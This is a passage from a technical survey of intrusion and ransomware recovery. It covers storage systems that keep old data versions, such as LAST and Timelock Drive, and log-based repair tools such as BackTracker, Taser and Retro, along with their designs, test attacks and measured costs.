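If the drive fills up before three days have passed, it stops accepting requests. Strunk and colleagues had rejected this because it locks out legitimate users, but Wang and colleagues treat the lockout as an alarm. Users will notice it at once, and the history of the last few days is safe. An intruder who writes junk slowly leaves a longer window for detection. This defence protects the old data but lets an intruder shut down the drive.

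But three days is too short for many attacks. *SGX-SSD* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user updates a file on 2 March and malware encrypts it on 4 March. For the next four days, the malware decrypts the file whenever the user opens it, so nothing looks wrong. The drive may erase the good version after 7 March, before the user discovers the attack on 8 March. The malware can also shorten the window to its three-day minimum by writing large amounts of data.

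Ahn and colleagues propose letting users choose how long the drive keeps old versions of each important file, with no history kept for the rest. With five days of protection, the file in the example would survive. The settings pass through SGX, a feature of Intel processors that protects a program even from the operating system, so malware cannot shorten the chosen periods. However, users must know in advance which files an attacker will damage. The drive also needs a modified file system, because on its own it can identify only numbered blocks, not files.

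### Work from 2025 and 2026

Zhu and colleagues found that Almanac's drive doesn't always erase the oldest data first. It records roughly when data became invalid, but not the exact order, and it has too little memory to keep even this record for all data. As a result, it can erase part of a recently deleted file while keeping much older data, and even a partial loss can make a file unusable, as when a PDF loses only its header.

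The LAST design separates writes that replace existing data from writes to new locations, and stores the replacements in the order they arrive. This order shows when each old version became invalid, so garbage collection can start with the versions that became invalid first. On an emulated drive, LAST kept old data for an average of 52.6 days, compared with 32.6 days for the LAST researchers' reimplementation of Almanac's design. In another test, which deleted 1,000 files and then continued writing, LAST kept all of the files' data and the Almanac design kept 41.6%. LAST increased response times by 1.5% in normal use and 5.1% during garbage collection.

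A longer window doesn't help if an intruder finds a way around it. Rosenblum, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Timelock Drive*, cite earlier research in which attackers erased old versions from such drives using the trim command, which marks data that an SSD may discard. They attribute this to the large amount of firmware that has to be correct. In their design, the software that manages versions runs on the ordinary computer, where an intruder may take it over. A small separate controller only refuses writes to locked blocks. Its program has about 400 lines, and they proved mathematically that nobody can bypass a lock.

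A block stays frozen while it holds current data. When the computer writes a newer version elsewhere, it releases the old block, which starts a countdown, and the block stays frozen until the countdown ends. Suppose the firm with the pump price list sets the countdown to 30 days. The attacker changes the price on Monday, which releases the block with the $100 price, but nobody can overwrite it for the next 30 days. If the attacker takes over the computer and releases every block on the drive, they all stay frozen for the same 30 days.

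Because the controller forbids overwriting, it must also keep its own records in a log that only grows. Each entry includes the time of the lock, so a recovery program can ignore anything locked after the break-in, including false entries the intruder added. Rosenblum and colleagues recovered the files after attacks by all 18 ransomware samples they tried. The slowdown was below 1% in every workload, but the speed tests ran the controller's program on the main computer instead of a separate device. An intruder could presumably still fill the free space with locked junk, which would stop new work but leave the old data intact.

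*SxSSD* (2026) describes a programmable drive that can run a recovery policy like FlashGuard's, with writes taking 3.74% longer on average. *Learning the Language of NVMe Streams for Ransomware Detection* (2025) describes a detector inside the drive's controller, where malware cannot switch it off. After detection, the drive can restore files that the ransomware had already damaged.

### Separating the attacker's writes from the user's

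Ransomware is comparatively easy to detect because it reads and encrypts many files in a short time. But a change from $100 to $10 in a price list looks like any other edit. If the firm used S4, it would still have the correct price and a record of Monday's write to the file. The record would show an employee's name, though, because the attacker logged in with a stolen password. The device also cannot determine that Tuesday's invoice is wrong and Wednesday's memo is fine.

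Rosenblum and colleagues do not try to solve this problem. They assume investigators can work out when the break-in happened, or can try several dates and check the results. Their system then returns the whole drive to its last checkpoint before that time, normally less than an hour earlier, and they accept that all later work may be lost. The firm would lose the memo along with the invoice, just as with Sunday's backup. Zhu and colleagues also list the lack of context about stored data as a limitation of LAST.

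S4's audit log allows a more selective repair. If investigators know which computer the intruder controlled and when, they can list every file that computer changed during that time. They can also look for indirect damage by checking which files a computer read just before it wrote others. For example, if an intruder altered a program's source code, the compiled program probably needs replacing too.

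Strunk and colleagues call such estimates imperfect. A computer may read one file shortly before writing another even though the two are unrelated, which creates a false dependency. Computers also keep recently used files in their own memory, so a later read may never reach the device, in which case the log misses a real link. The requests that do reach the device don't identify which program on the computer made them. Strunk and colleagues left the tools for tracing damage through these records to future work.

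## Taser: removing every file change the attack may have touched

Taser, which Goel and colleagues built at the University of Toronto, traces the damage from an attack through a computer's files and undoes it. Unlike S4, which recorded only the requests that reached the storage device, Taser records activity inside the operating system, so its log also identifies the program behind each read and write. An auditor keeps this log, an analyzer determines which files are tainted, and a resolver repairs them.

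### Recording what programs do

The auditor is an existing system called Forensix. It runs in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and logs programs' requests to start other programs, use files or communicate over the network. It sends the log over a separate network to a second computer, which only ever adds to it, so an intruder on the first computer cannot easily erase it.

An intruder who took over the kernel could still falsify the log at its source. Goel and colleagues considered this unlikely because the kernel accounted for roughly a tenth or less of the known vulnerabilities in three versions of Red Hat Linux. They also blocked the usual ways of modifying a running kernel, which stopped two rootkits (tools that hide an intruder's presence) in their tests.

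Taser was also tested on a real intrusion. *Intrusion Analysis and Recovery* (Farhadi, 2005), a thesis on Taser's resolver, describes how an unknown attacker broke into the test machine through its file-transfer server. The attacker created an account, installed a rootkit from a file disguised as a picture, and then tried a second rootkit that attacks the kernel, which failed. Farhadi used the log to replay the attacker's session and recreate files the attacker had deleted.

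### Tracing back to the break-in

An administrator often notices a result of the attack first, such as a strange file, and must then find the attack action. King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* describes BackTracker, an earlier tool that does this by reading the log backwards.

Suppose an administrator discovers at 10:00 that someone has replaced the computer's login program, and the log contains these events:

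- 9:19: the web server receives data from an outside connection.
- 9:20: the web server starts a command shell.
- 9:30: the shell starts an installer.
- 9:40: the installer writes the login program.
- 9:45: the installer reads a settings file.
- 9:50: a backup program reads the login program.

BackTracker starts at the bottom. It skips the backup program, which read the login program but didn't change it. It also skips the settings file, because the installer read it only after writing the login program. At the 9:40 entry, it adds the installer to the dependency graph, then looks for anything that influenced the installer before 9:40. This leads it to the shell, then the web server and finally the outside connection.

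King and Chen tested BackTracker on a computer they had deliberately left open to attack. For one break-in, the log covered 24 hours and contained about 155,000 objects (mainly files and running programs) and 1.2 million events. The backward trace reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events. Filtering out unchanged files, four widely shared files and some minor helper programs left 24 objects and 28 events, few enough to read as a diagram. On a very busy system, logging added 9% to running time and produced 1.2 GB of data a day.

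The trace can stop too early if an intruder steals a password in one session and uses it to log in later, because nothing in the log connects the two sessions. BackTracker would lead the administrator to the second login, which at least suggests that someone stole a password.

Taser searches back in the same way, stopping at the administrator's estimate of when the attack began. It then lists possible sources of the attack, and the administrator chooses among them. Every later step depends on this choice, so a wrong one would make the recovery wrong too.

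### Following the damage forward

Taser next reads the log forward from the attack action to find what else is tainted. A tainted program taints every program it starts and every file it changes. A program becomes tainted if it runs or reads a tainted file, or receives data from a tainted connection.

Taser's resolver uses *selective redo*, which starts from the current files and leaves the untainted ones alone. For each file with tainted contents, it takes the old version from a checkpoint made before the attack and replays the legitimate writes up to the first tainted one. Restoring the whole checkpoint and replaying every legitimate file change made since would be slow.

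Taser replays a change by copying the recorded data back into the file, without rerunning the program that produced it. In the small-firm example, it would therefore remove the $200 invoice but could not produce the correct one. It also does not retry legitimate actions that failed because of the attack.

Taser treats a file's name, contents and attributes (its owner and access permissions) as separate objects. This makes repair faster because the log records the complete new name or attributes after every change, so the resolver can restore the last legitimate value in one step. For contents, the log stores only the changes to save space, so the resolver has to replay them in order. In a small example with two files, selective redo replays four operations instead of ten. The separation also lets the analyzer distinguish a program that only looked up a tainted file's name from one that read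 its contents.

### False dependencies through shared files

If applied strictly, these rules taint far too much. In Farhadi's example, an attacker adds one account to `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Linux lists its user accounts. Every later login reads that file, which taints every later session and all the files changed in it, even if nobody else ever uses the new account. King and Chen had warned that forward tracking would soon mark every file and program for this reason. An intruder could also cause this deliberately by touching every file on the system.

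Security researchers now call this problem dependency explosion. *ProGQL* (2025) attributes it to tools that infer dependencies mainly from the order of events. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that existing investigation tools still keep many irrelevant items.

Taser's first remedy is to offer policies that ignore some kinds of dependency. The letters in the policy names stand for interprocess communication (messages and signals between running programs), attributes, names and contents.

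| Policy | Dependencies ignored | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | none | none |
| NoI | messages and signals between programs | none |
| NoIA | also reading a file's attributes | attributes |
| NoIAN | also reading a file's name | attributes, names |
| NoIANC | also reading a file's contents | attributes, names, contents |

Even under NoIANC, the loosest policy, a tainted program taints every program it starts and every file it writes, and a program becomes tainted if it runs a tainted file or reads from a tainted connection. The prototype did not include the Conservative policy because Forensix did not capture all communication between programs, as Po (2005) explains in *Determining Intrusion Activity for File-System Recovery*.

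The second remedy is the *dependency interval*, which limits how long something stays tainted. A web server process may handle an attacker's request at 10:00 and an employee's at 10:01. Without intervals, the process would stay tainted until it exited, and so would taint the employee's work. Taser starts a new interval when the process reads from a different connection. Taint on a file's contents ends when a program deletes or empties the file, much as a clean overwrite takes a database item off the tainted list. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes the dense, noisy histories of long-running programs as a recurring challenge for investigators.

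The third is a *white list* of files that do not pass taint to the programs that read them. By default, it contained login records, command histories and device files such as `/dev/null`, which discards anything written to it. If an attacker changes a white-listed file, Taser still repairs it but ignores any effect on the programs that read it.

### Resolving conflicts

Under the looser policies, a legitimate user may have built on something that Taser wants to remove. Taser resolves most of these conflicts automatically:

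- If a user saved a file in a directory the attacker created, Taser keeps the directory and adds `.nonexistent` to its name.
- If a user deleted a file the attacker had renamed or altered, Taser brings it back with `.removed` added to its name, because the user might otherwise have kept it.
- If a user recreated a file the attacker had deleted, Taser keeps both and adds a version number to the older one's name.
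- If a user renamed a file the attacker created, or reset permissions the attacker had changed, the user's last choice stands.

These rules avoid destroying legitimate work, but someone has to inspect the renamed files afterwards.

Conflicts in a file's contents are harder to resolve. If an employee edits a document after an attacker has altered it, the edit may depend on the attacker's text, and a program can't tell whether it does because ordinary files have no common structure. Taser treats the edit as dependent and leaves the conflict to a person. Farhadi's resolver makes an exception for text that a legitimate program added to the end of a file, since its position doesn't depend on what the attacker wrote. A new line at the bottom of the price list would therefore survive, but someone would have to re-enter a correction in the middle. Goel and colleagues suggest adding tools for particular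 file formats, but they had not tried this.

### Six test recoveries

Goel and colleagues ran a photo-album website with simulated visitors for about a week. On the same computer they staged four attacks and two incidents that began with an administrator's mistake:

- **Illegal storage.** An attacker creates an administrator account and hides 500 pictures in another user's directory.
- **Content destruction.** An attacker deletes a programmer's files, and the programmer restores one from a backup copy and rearranges the rest.
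- **Unhappy student.** An attacker makes a professor's grades file writable, one accomplice changes it, and another copies the altered version.
- **Compromised database.** An attacker installs a secret way back in, returns six hours later and deletes database records.
- **Software installation.** An administrator installs a media player in the wrong directory.
- **Inexperienced administrator.** An administrator gives a guest account a weak password, and an attacker guesses it and uploads pictures to the photo album.

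The evaluation compared Taser with restoring a checkpoint made just before the incident, which is the best case for a backup. The table shows how many legitimate changes were lost when the repair was done one day later, with any missed attack changes in brackets.

| Scenario | Repairs needed | Checkpoint | NoI | NoIAN | NoIANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal storage | 507 | 633 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
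| Content destruction | 739 | 1,877 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhappy student | 167 | 1,106 | 2 | 0 | 0 (1 missed) |
| Compromised database | 3 | 814 | 0 | 0 | 0 (2 missed) |
| Software installation | 350 | 1,542 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inexperienced administrator | 39 | 1,366 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

When the repair was delayed by a week, restoring the checkpoint would have lost between 2,557 and 5,338 legitimate changes. Taser still lost no more than 11, so the delay reduced its accuracy very little.

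The errors follow from the policies, and no policy was best in every scenario. In the student scenario, NoI tainted the second accomplice's whole session and removed two unrelated files. NoIANC ignored the reading of the grades file, so it missed the illicit copy. NoIAN recovered correctly. In the software scenario, the administrator later saved a browser plug-in in a directory that the faulty installation had created. NoI deleted the plug-in, while the other two kept it in a directory whose name had `.nonexistent` added.

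On the photo-album server, switching off intervals raised false positives in the last scenario from 11 to 415 under NoI and NoIAN, and from 0 to 125 under NoIANC. The increase would have been larger if the web server hadn't regularly replaced its worker processes.

However, the table makes Taser look somewhat better than it was, because it shows results after tuning. In two scenarios, the first runs of NoI and NoIAN undid many more legitimate changes. The researchers then added the files responsible to the white list, which were the account and password files in one scenario and the album's index files in the other. An administrator in a real recovery would have to find such files without knowing the right answer in advance.

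Taser also lost legitimate database updates, which the zero false-positive counts do not show. Under NoI and NoIAN, it returned the database files to their state just before the attacker's second login. This kept six hours of legitimate updates that restoring the checkpoint would have lost, but Taser could not recover the updates made after that login. The test counted files, and both database files needed repair, so the lost updates did not count as false positives. A method that works on transactions could have kept many of them.

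Goel and colleagues recommend running all the policies and comparing their results. Repairs that every policy proposes are probably correct, and an administrator can check the few that only some policies propose. This worked in their tests, but they had designed the incidents, and much of the other activity was simulated visits to a photo album that most of the attacks never touched. They write that more experience using Taser on real attacks is needed.

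### What logging and repair cost

The test computers were ordinary 2005 machines. The photo-album server's log grew by 13.3 million operations, or 1.9 GB, a day, and logging did not noticeably slow the server. Under heavy load, logging reduced a web server's throughput by 7.4% and slowed a large compilation by 0.6%. The compressed logs from those two tests would have grown by 11 GB and 8 GB a day. At 11 GB a day, logs covering the 122-day median for espionage that Kutscher reports would take up about 1.3 TB.

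Repairing files took about a minute or less under any of the Taser policies, because the attacks changed relatively few files. Finding the tainted files took longer. Under NoI, it averaged 4.5 minutes for a day-old attack and 58 minutes for a week-old one, because the analyzer had to go through everything the computer had done since the attack. At the weekly rate, analyzing a 122-day-old attack would have taken about 17 hours. About 80% of the analysis time was spent fetching records from a general-purpose database, so a purpose-built log could have been much faster.

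### An attacker on the white list

The illegal-storage scenario shows how white lists can fail. The attacker added an account called root100 to `/etc/passwd`, logged in with it two days later and downloaded two more pictures. The researchers had white-listed that file so that Taser would not undo other users' sessions. As a result, NoIAN and NoIANC did not connect the second login to the attack, and both pictures survived the repair. NoI detected them only because the new session used root100's home directory, which was tainted. An attacker who avoided every directory from the first session might have escaped all three policies.

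The white list treats all readers of a file alike, although the attacker's login depended on the new account and the other logins did not. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* (Shafique, Po and Goel, 2006) proposes testing each reader separately. The method reruns a session with the file's pre-attack version and treats the dependency as real if the session's behaviour changes. Without the extra account, the attacker's login fails, while an ordinary user's session runs much as before. An equivalence check on the whole file would not separate these cases, because the file has changed for every reader.

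Programs rarely behave identically twice, even with the same inputs. The researchers therefore first repeated each session four times with the altered file to measure its normal variation, and then ran it once with the clean file. They compared each run's list of system calls (requests to the kernel) with the original list, counting the lines in common, *c*, and the lines that differed, *d*. From these they calculated two ratios:

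common ratio = c(test) ÷ c(minimum) + c(deviation) ÷ c(mean)

difference ratio = d(test) ÷ d(maximum) − d(deviation) ÷ d(mean)

The minimum, maximum, mean and deviation come from the four practice runs. If the common ratio is below 1 and the difference ratio is above 1, the clean file changed the session more than normal variation would explain, so the method treats the dependency as real.

One test of this used an attack in which the intruder changed the password file in one session and returned in two later ones. Two legitimate sessions took place in between and afterwards. Taser's default rules would have tainted all four later sessions.

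| Later session | Common ratio | Difference ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate remote login | 1.02 | 0.93 | independent |
| Attacker's remote login | 0.70 | 7.87 | dependent |
| Attacker's file transfer | 0.53 | 1.99 | dependent |
| Legitimate file transfer | 1.02 | 0.94 | independent |

All four results were correct, but they came from a single staged attack, and the researchers did the replays by hand because they had not finished the software. An attacker who knew about the test could make a program behave erratically on purpose, so that its normal variation hid the effect of the clean file. Shafique and colleagues expected more practice runs to help with variation in general. The method checks only links that Taser has already found through file reads, so it cannot find a link that was never logged.

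Shafique and colleagues used the second run only to decide whether to undo a session, and discarded its output. Retro keeps the output of such runs as the repaired state. Kim and colleagues report that Retro avoided the false positives and false negatives of earlier systems.

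## Retro: re-running the legitimate actions the attack influenced

Kim and colleagues built Retro, a recovery system for a single Linux computer, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2010. Like Taser, it logs what programs do and starts from an attack action the administrator has identified. It then reruns legitimate work that used tainted data, this time on clean data, whereas Taser removes such work unless its policy ignores the link. Retro aims to produce the files the computer would have held if the attack had never happened.

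In the paper's main example, an intruder called Eve gains administrator rights, deletes the last hour of the system log and adds an account for herself to the password file, `/etc/passwd`. She installs a web script that lets her run commands from outside, and then a bot, a program that takes orders over the network. To keep the bot restarting, she adds a line to `texi2pdf`, a script that users run to turn documents into PDF files. Meanwhile the administrator, root, creates an account for a new user, Alice, who logs in and runs `texi2pdf` on a document. A good repair would remove Eve's account and keep Alice's, although both are in the same file, and would remove the bot without losing Alice's document.

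### What Retro records

A kernel module logs every system call that reads or changes something outside the program, along with the call's arguments and result. The file system also takes regular snapshots, for example once a day, which serve as checkpoints. Kim and colleagues call the combined record an *action history graph*. It contains files and other data, running programs, and the actions that connect them, in the order they happened.

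Taser's graph has similar links, but Retro's also records enough detail to repeat an action and to test whether its inputs have changed. For each file read, Retro stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, to check later whether the same read would return the same data.

### One repair, step by step

The administrator first reboots the computer to clear its memory, because Retro repairs only files. Retro then replaces the attack action with a harmless one. If the attack action wrote to a file, the replacement writes nothing. If a user ran malware by accident, the replacement runs `/bin/true`, a program that does nothing. If a server read a malicious request, Retro deletes the request, as if the attacker had never sent it.

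Suppose the attack action is Eve's write to the password file. (In practice it would more likely be the network connection through which she came in.) Retro rolls the file back to a checkpoint from before the write and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the earliest action, not yet considered, that reads or changes anything under repair.
2. Run an equivalence check on its inputs. Kim and colleagues call these checks predicates.
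3. If the inputs match and the action's results are still in place, skip it.
4. Otherwise, roll back the program and the data it used to the right moment, and re-execute the action. Whatever it changes is now under repair too.

The repair ends when no actions remain. In the simplest version of the example, it goes like this:

| Action, in order | Equivalence check | What Retro does |
|---|---|---|
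| Eve adds her account | none (attack action) | replaces it with an empty write |
| root runs `useradd alice`, which reads the file | different: Eve's line is gone | re-executes it, adding Alice to the clean file |
| Alice logs in, and the login program looks up her line | the same line | skips the rest of the login |

The condition about results in step 3 matters when the checkpoint is much older than the attack. Suppose the last snapshot is from midnight, root added a user named Bob at nine, and Eve broke in at ten. Rolling the file back to midnight erases Bob's line too. Retro must then repeat the write that created Bob's account, even though nothing about the account depended on Eve.

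A re-executed program may also use files that it did not use the first time. For example, a program that looked for a file Eve had deleted will now find that file, and Retro adds the new link to the graph. Legitimate actions that failed because of the attack can therefore succeed during repair, whereas Taser never retries them.

### Narrowing the dependencies

Every login reads the whole password file, so Eve's extra line changes an input to every later login. Re-executing all of them would be slow, and often impossible because the users are no longer connected. Taser white-listed this file, so its repair could miss an attacker's own later login. Retro instead uses *refinement*, recording the same activity at several levels of detail.

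`sshd`, the program that handles remote logins, looks up a user by calling `getpwnam`, a standard library function that reads the whole password file but returns only that user's line. Retro logs each such call as a separate action, so it can repeat `getpwnam("alice")` without repeating the login. If the function returns the same line as before, Retro treats Alice's session as unaffected by Eve's change. For Eve's login, the function no longer finds an account, so that session has to change. Shafique and colleagues separated an attacker's logins from other people's by re-running whole sessions several times, while Retro needs to repeat only one function call per login.

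Refinement also works for directories. Nearly every program uses `/tmp`, a shared directory for temporary files, so a log that treated it as one object would link all those programs. Retro records each file name in the directory separately, so two programs that use different names don't depend on each other, though a program that lists the whole directory depends on every name in it.

At the lowest level, Retro can repeat a single system call. To restore Bob's line, it repeats one write instead of running `useradd` again.

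Retro trusts these levels to different degrees. The kernel controls every change to a directory, so an ordinary program cannot bypass the records of individual names. But a library function runs inside the program that calls it, and an attacker who controls the program can write to the password file without calling the function. Retro therefore keeps the link to the whole password file instead of dividing it into separate objects for each user, and uses the function only to decide how much to re-execute.

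The check can still miss an attack if `getpwnam` has a bug. Eve could write a line that takes control of `sshd` when the function reads the file. The function might still return the correct line for Alice, so the check would pass and the damage would remain. Kim and colleagues assume that the library functions they cover have no such bugs.

### Running a trojaned program again

A trojaned program is one that an attacker has altered to do something harmful alongside its normal work, such as the `texi2pdf` script that Eve modified. Once Retro restores the script, the equivalence check fails for every run that used Eve's version, so Retro has to run the script again.

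Retro re-runs programs under *shepherded re-execution*, which uses a Linux debugging feature to pause the program before each system call. Retro compares the call with the one in the log. If the call and its inputs are the same, Retro returns the logged result without performing the call again.

`texi2pdf` does most of its work by running other programs one after another. The repaired script starts the legitimate programs exactly as the trojaned version did, so Retro keeps their results and does not have to make Alice's PDF again. Eve's line is gone, so the script no longer starts the bot. Retro replaces the logged call that started it with an action that does nothing, then propagates this change through the graph to undo everything the bot did.

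Matching the two sequences of calls is partly guesswork, because a repaired program may make new calls or leave out old ones. Retro matches them in order, adds any new calls to the graph and cancels logged calls that have no match. Poor matching makes Retro re-execute more than it needs to, but Kim and colleagues say the result is still correct.

The prototype can restart a program only from its beginning, because saving the state of a running program is difficult. This matters little for a short script, but a server such as `sshd` normally starts when the computer boots. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich point out in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* that undoing an attack on such a server would require re-executing everything it had done since boot.

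Retro also has a white list, but it works differently from Taser's. To save space, Retro does not log the data that `gcc` and `ld`, two programs used in compiling software, read and write. It still records which files they used. If an attack may have affected a run of either program, Retro repeats the whole run. This makes repair slower, but the white list does not hide dependencies.

### Alice's user number

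Re-execution can also produce a result that is correct but different from the original. Linux identifies each user by a number, and `useradd` normally assigns the next free one. Suppose Eve's account got 1001 and Alice's got 1002. When Retro runs `useradd alice` again without Eve's account, Alice gets 1001. This changes her line in the password file, so the equivalence check on her login fails, and Retro has to re-execute her entire session.

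Kim and colleagues ran into this problem during their tests and solved it by handling `useradd` as a special case. Retro first tries to add Alice under her old number and runs the full program only if that number is no longer available.

The fix works, but it covers only one command. Any program that assigns the next invoice number or picks a random name could cause the same problem, and someone would have to notice it and write another rule. A general solution would need to distinguish the choices a program must make again from those it can safely keep.

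### Screens and network connections

Repair can change what a user would have seen on the screen. If Alice listed the files in `/tmp` while Eve's files were there, the repaired listing is shorter. Retro cannot change what Alice has already read, so as a compensating action it emails her the differences between the old and new output.

This partly covers damage that spreads through what people read and remember, which no log can trace. *System-level Support for Intrusion Recovery* (Bacs, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who deletes the antivirus program and a user who then writes a memo saying that the computer has none. Recovery restores the program but leaves the memo as it is. If the user had discovered the loss at a Retro terminal, the email would at least show that the earlier output was wrong, but the user would still have to remember the memo and correct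 it.

Network connections are harder because Retro controls only one end. It records all traffic, and if a re-executed program sends something different from before, repair pauses and the administrator has three options:

- **Ignore the change.** This is right for Eve's own login session, which should no longer exist.
- **Send the new data and wait for a reply.** This suits requests that are safe to repeat, such as looking up the address of a website.
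- **Redo the exchange by hand.** This may be necessary if, for example, the computer would now give a different answer to a mail server that contacted it last week.

Bacs and colleagues criticise Retro for these pauses, since a repair cannot continue until someone answers. The pauses matter less if they are rare, and in most of the tests the repair paused once or not at all.

### Ten test attacks

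Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. Two were real attacks on a honeypot, a computer set up to attract attackers, which they ran for three weeks and which accepted any password for root. Most intruders only ran a bot or scanned other machines, so the researchers chose the two who did the most interesting damage. One had changed root's password, and the other had run a program that removed traces of the login from the system logs. Two more attacks, Eve's and one that replaced `sshd` with a trojaned version, were designed to be difficult. The other six came from the Taser evaluation.

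Retro removed all the damage in each case and lost no legitimate work that anyone wanted to keep. According to the paper's summary, six attacks needed no input from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two needed actions redone by hand. The detailed results better fit counts of five, three and two, because they also list one question for the password change. Root had tried and failed to log in after the attack. That attempt depended on the changed password, and a person told Retro to ignore it.

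For the first four attacks, the researchers also measured how much the equivalence checks saved:

| Attack | Processes repaired, with checks | Without checks | Files repaired, with checks | Without checks | Questions to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password change | 1 | 430 | 4 | 274 | 1 |
| Log cleaning | 59 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Eve's attack | 58 | 513 | 75 | 300 | 1 |
| Trojaned `sshd` | 530 | 530 | 303 | 303 | 3 |

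The checks helped most when the attacker changed a small part of a file that many programs read. In Eve's attack, the checks reduced the number of processes (individual runs of a program) from 513 to 58. They made almost no difference to the log cleaning, where all 59 processes belonged to the attacker's own program and needed undoing anyway. They did not help with the trojaned `sshd`, because every login had run the attacker's program.

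These first four tests involved very little legitimate activity. Root logged in and added Alice, and Alice logged in to edit and build a document. The whole workload made 16,239 system calls, whereas compiling the Linux kernel once on the same system made 5.7 million. The tests show that the method can separate an attacker's changes from other people's in difficult cases, but they are much weaker evidence of how many questions would come up after a whole office had worked for two weeks.

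### The comparison with Taser

Kim and colleagues also compared Retro with Taser's policies, which range from NoI, the strictest one that Taser's researchers tested, to NoIANC, which ignores the most dependencies:

| Scenario | NoI | NoIAN | NoIANC | Retro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal storage | false positives | false negatives | false negatives | correct |
| Content destruction | correct | correct | false negatives | correct |
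| Unhappy student | false positives | correct | false negatives | correct |
| Compromised database | false positives | false positives | false negatives | correct |
| Software installation | false positives | correct | correct | correct, with manual work |
| Inexperienced administrator | false positives | false positives | correct | correct, after one confirmation |

Retro uses the same method in every scenario. No Taser policy was right in more than three, and an administrator would not know in advance which policy to choose.

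In the illegal-storage scenario, the attacker had replaced `ls`, the command that lists files, with a version that hid the illegal pictures. Retro re-ran all the past `ls` commands with the genuine program. The pictures were now gone, so the output was the same as before and Retro didn't need to email anyone. In the student scenario, the command that copied the altered grades failed when Retro re-ran it, so Retro emailed the attackers about the failure.

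The table makes Taser look somewhat worse than it was, because it shows only whether a policy made any errors. The single browser plug-in that NoI removed in the software case counts as much as a hundred lost files would. After tuning the white list, Goel and colleagues never found more than 11 false positives. In the database case, however, the table is fairer than their count, because it includes the legitimate updates that Taser lost.

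Two of the scenarios were also easier for Retro than the originals would have been. In Taser's database test, remote clients sent updates to a continuously running MySQL server. Kim and colleagues used SQLite, a database that programs open directly as a file, and a user updated it with a short script. Retro could roll back the file and rerun the script without help. With the original setup, it would probably have had to re-execute the server from the start and ask about the clients' connections.

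In the software case, an administrator installed the wrong browser plug-in and then used the browser to download some files. Retro could not repeat the browsing, because websites may respond differently the second time, so it prompted the user to redo it. The user declined, knowing that the browser had saved nothing worth keeping. In Taser's version, the administrator had saved a useful plug-in during that session, so skipping the browsing would have lost it.

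### What logging and repair cost

The performance tests used a 2.8 GHz Intel Core i7 computer, an ordinary machine in 2010. The most realistic test used a website running HotCRP, a program that handles paper submissions for academic conferences. The researchers replayed requests modelled on the last 30 minutes before a 2007 conference deadline. The other two workloads were deliberately extreme. One compiled the Linux kernel repeatedly, and the other served small web pages as fast as possible.

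| Workload | Slowdown on one processor core | Slowdown with a second core for logging | Log per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference site | 35% | 2% | 4 GB |
| Kernel compilation | 89% | 19% | 100–150 GB |
| Small web pages | 127% | 33% | 100–150 GB |

A slowdown of 127% means the web server handled 3,195 requests a second instead of 7,260. A spare core removes most of this slowdown if the application does not need it.

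With a 2 TB disk, which cost about $100 in 2010, the conference site would have a recovery window of more than a year. The extreme workloads would fill the disk in about two weeks, roughly the median detection time that Kutscher reports. Covering the 122-day median for espionage would take 12 to 18 TB for the extreme workloads and about 500 GB for the conference site.

Taser's logging had much lower overhead, reducing a busy web server's throughput by only 7.4%. Much of the difference probably comes from the extra detail that Retro needs for re-execution.

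Le, Wang and colleagues, in *Trading Elephants for Ants*, consider Retro's logs too large and propose recording much less. Their system runs each application in a container, an isolated space on the same computer, and tracks only the files and messages that pass between containers. In a test with five students, the raw system-call logs took up 13.1 GB, but the system needed to keep only 12 MB of dependency records and 43 MB of old file versions. Recording less makes recovery less precise. If a word processor opens one tainted file, the system treats everything the program writes afterwards as tainted. It then restores the last clean version of each affected file without re-executing anything, so the small firm with the altered price list would lose the invoice again.

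Repair itself can be quick. In one test, an attacker added a line to a log file and a legitimate program later changed the same file. Retro repaired the file in 0.3 seconds when Retro's own log contained little else. When the attack took place during a kernel compilation, Retro's log was more than 10,000 times larger, but repair took 4.7 seconds, about 16 times as long. An index lets Retro find the entries for a particular file or program without reading the whole log. Rewinding the computer and replaying everything, as Brown and Patterson's mail server did, would have meant compiling the kernel again, which took almost five minutes even without logging.

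This attack was very small, however. Repair time depends mostly on how much the attack affected, so we can infer little from the 4.7 seconds about how long recovery from an attack that affected hundreds of programs would take.

### When every login goes through the attacker's program

The trojaned `sshd` is the hardest of the ten cases. Users could log in as usual, so they had no reason to suspect an attack. To undo it, Retro has to repeat every login since the attack with the genuine program. It cannot do this alone, because each session needs the user's own computer at the other end. The recorded traffic cannot be replayed either, because a new session would use new encryption keys. Retro therefore prompts the administrator to redo each session by hand.

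In the test, that meant three requests. On a server with 50 logins a day, an attack discovered after 14 days would leave about 700 sessions to redo. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system. They suggest that the administrator could instead use Retro's list of affected connections to inspect the files those sessions changed. This is better than searching the whole disk, but the recovery is still manual.

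The researchers assumed that administrators would discover such far-reaching attacks quickly. They argued that most attackers want to stay hidden, and that changes affecting the whole system are more likely to attract attention. This is plausible for an attack that breaks things, but less convincing for a trojaned login program, which can affect every user without changing anything they see. The researchers hope that a tool could detect when many unrelated logins all depend on one earlier session, but they did not build one.

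Bacs and colleagues go further and say that Retro in general needs attacks to be discovered very quickly, because its graphs otherwise become too hard to manage. The evidence doesn't support that for attacks involving only a few files and programs, where a long delay mainly requires more disk space for the logs.

A trojaned `sshd` could also collect passwords. Retro, like BackTracker, cannot connect a later login that uses a stolen password to the theft, so the administrator would have to find every such login and mark it as another attack action.

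Finding the first attack action can be difficult. Retro includes a tool like BackTracker that follows the graph backwards from a suspicious file, but the researchers did not evaluate it. If the administrator picks an action that came after the real break-in, the attacker's earlier actions will survive the repair. Kim and colleagues suggest applying a security patch retroactively, so that nobody has to identify the attack. Warp later adopted this approach.

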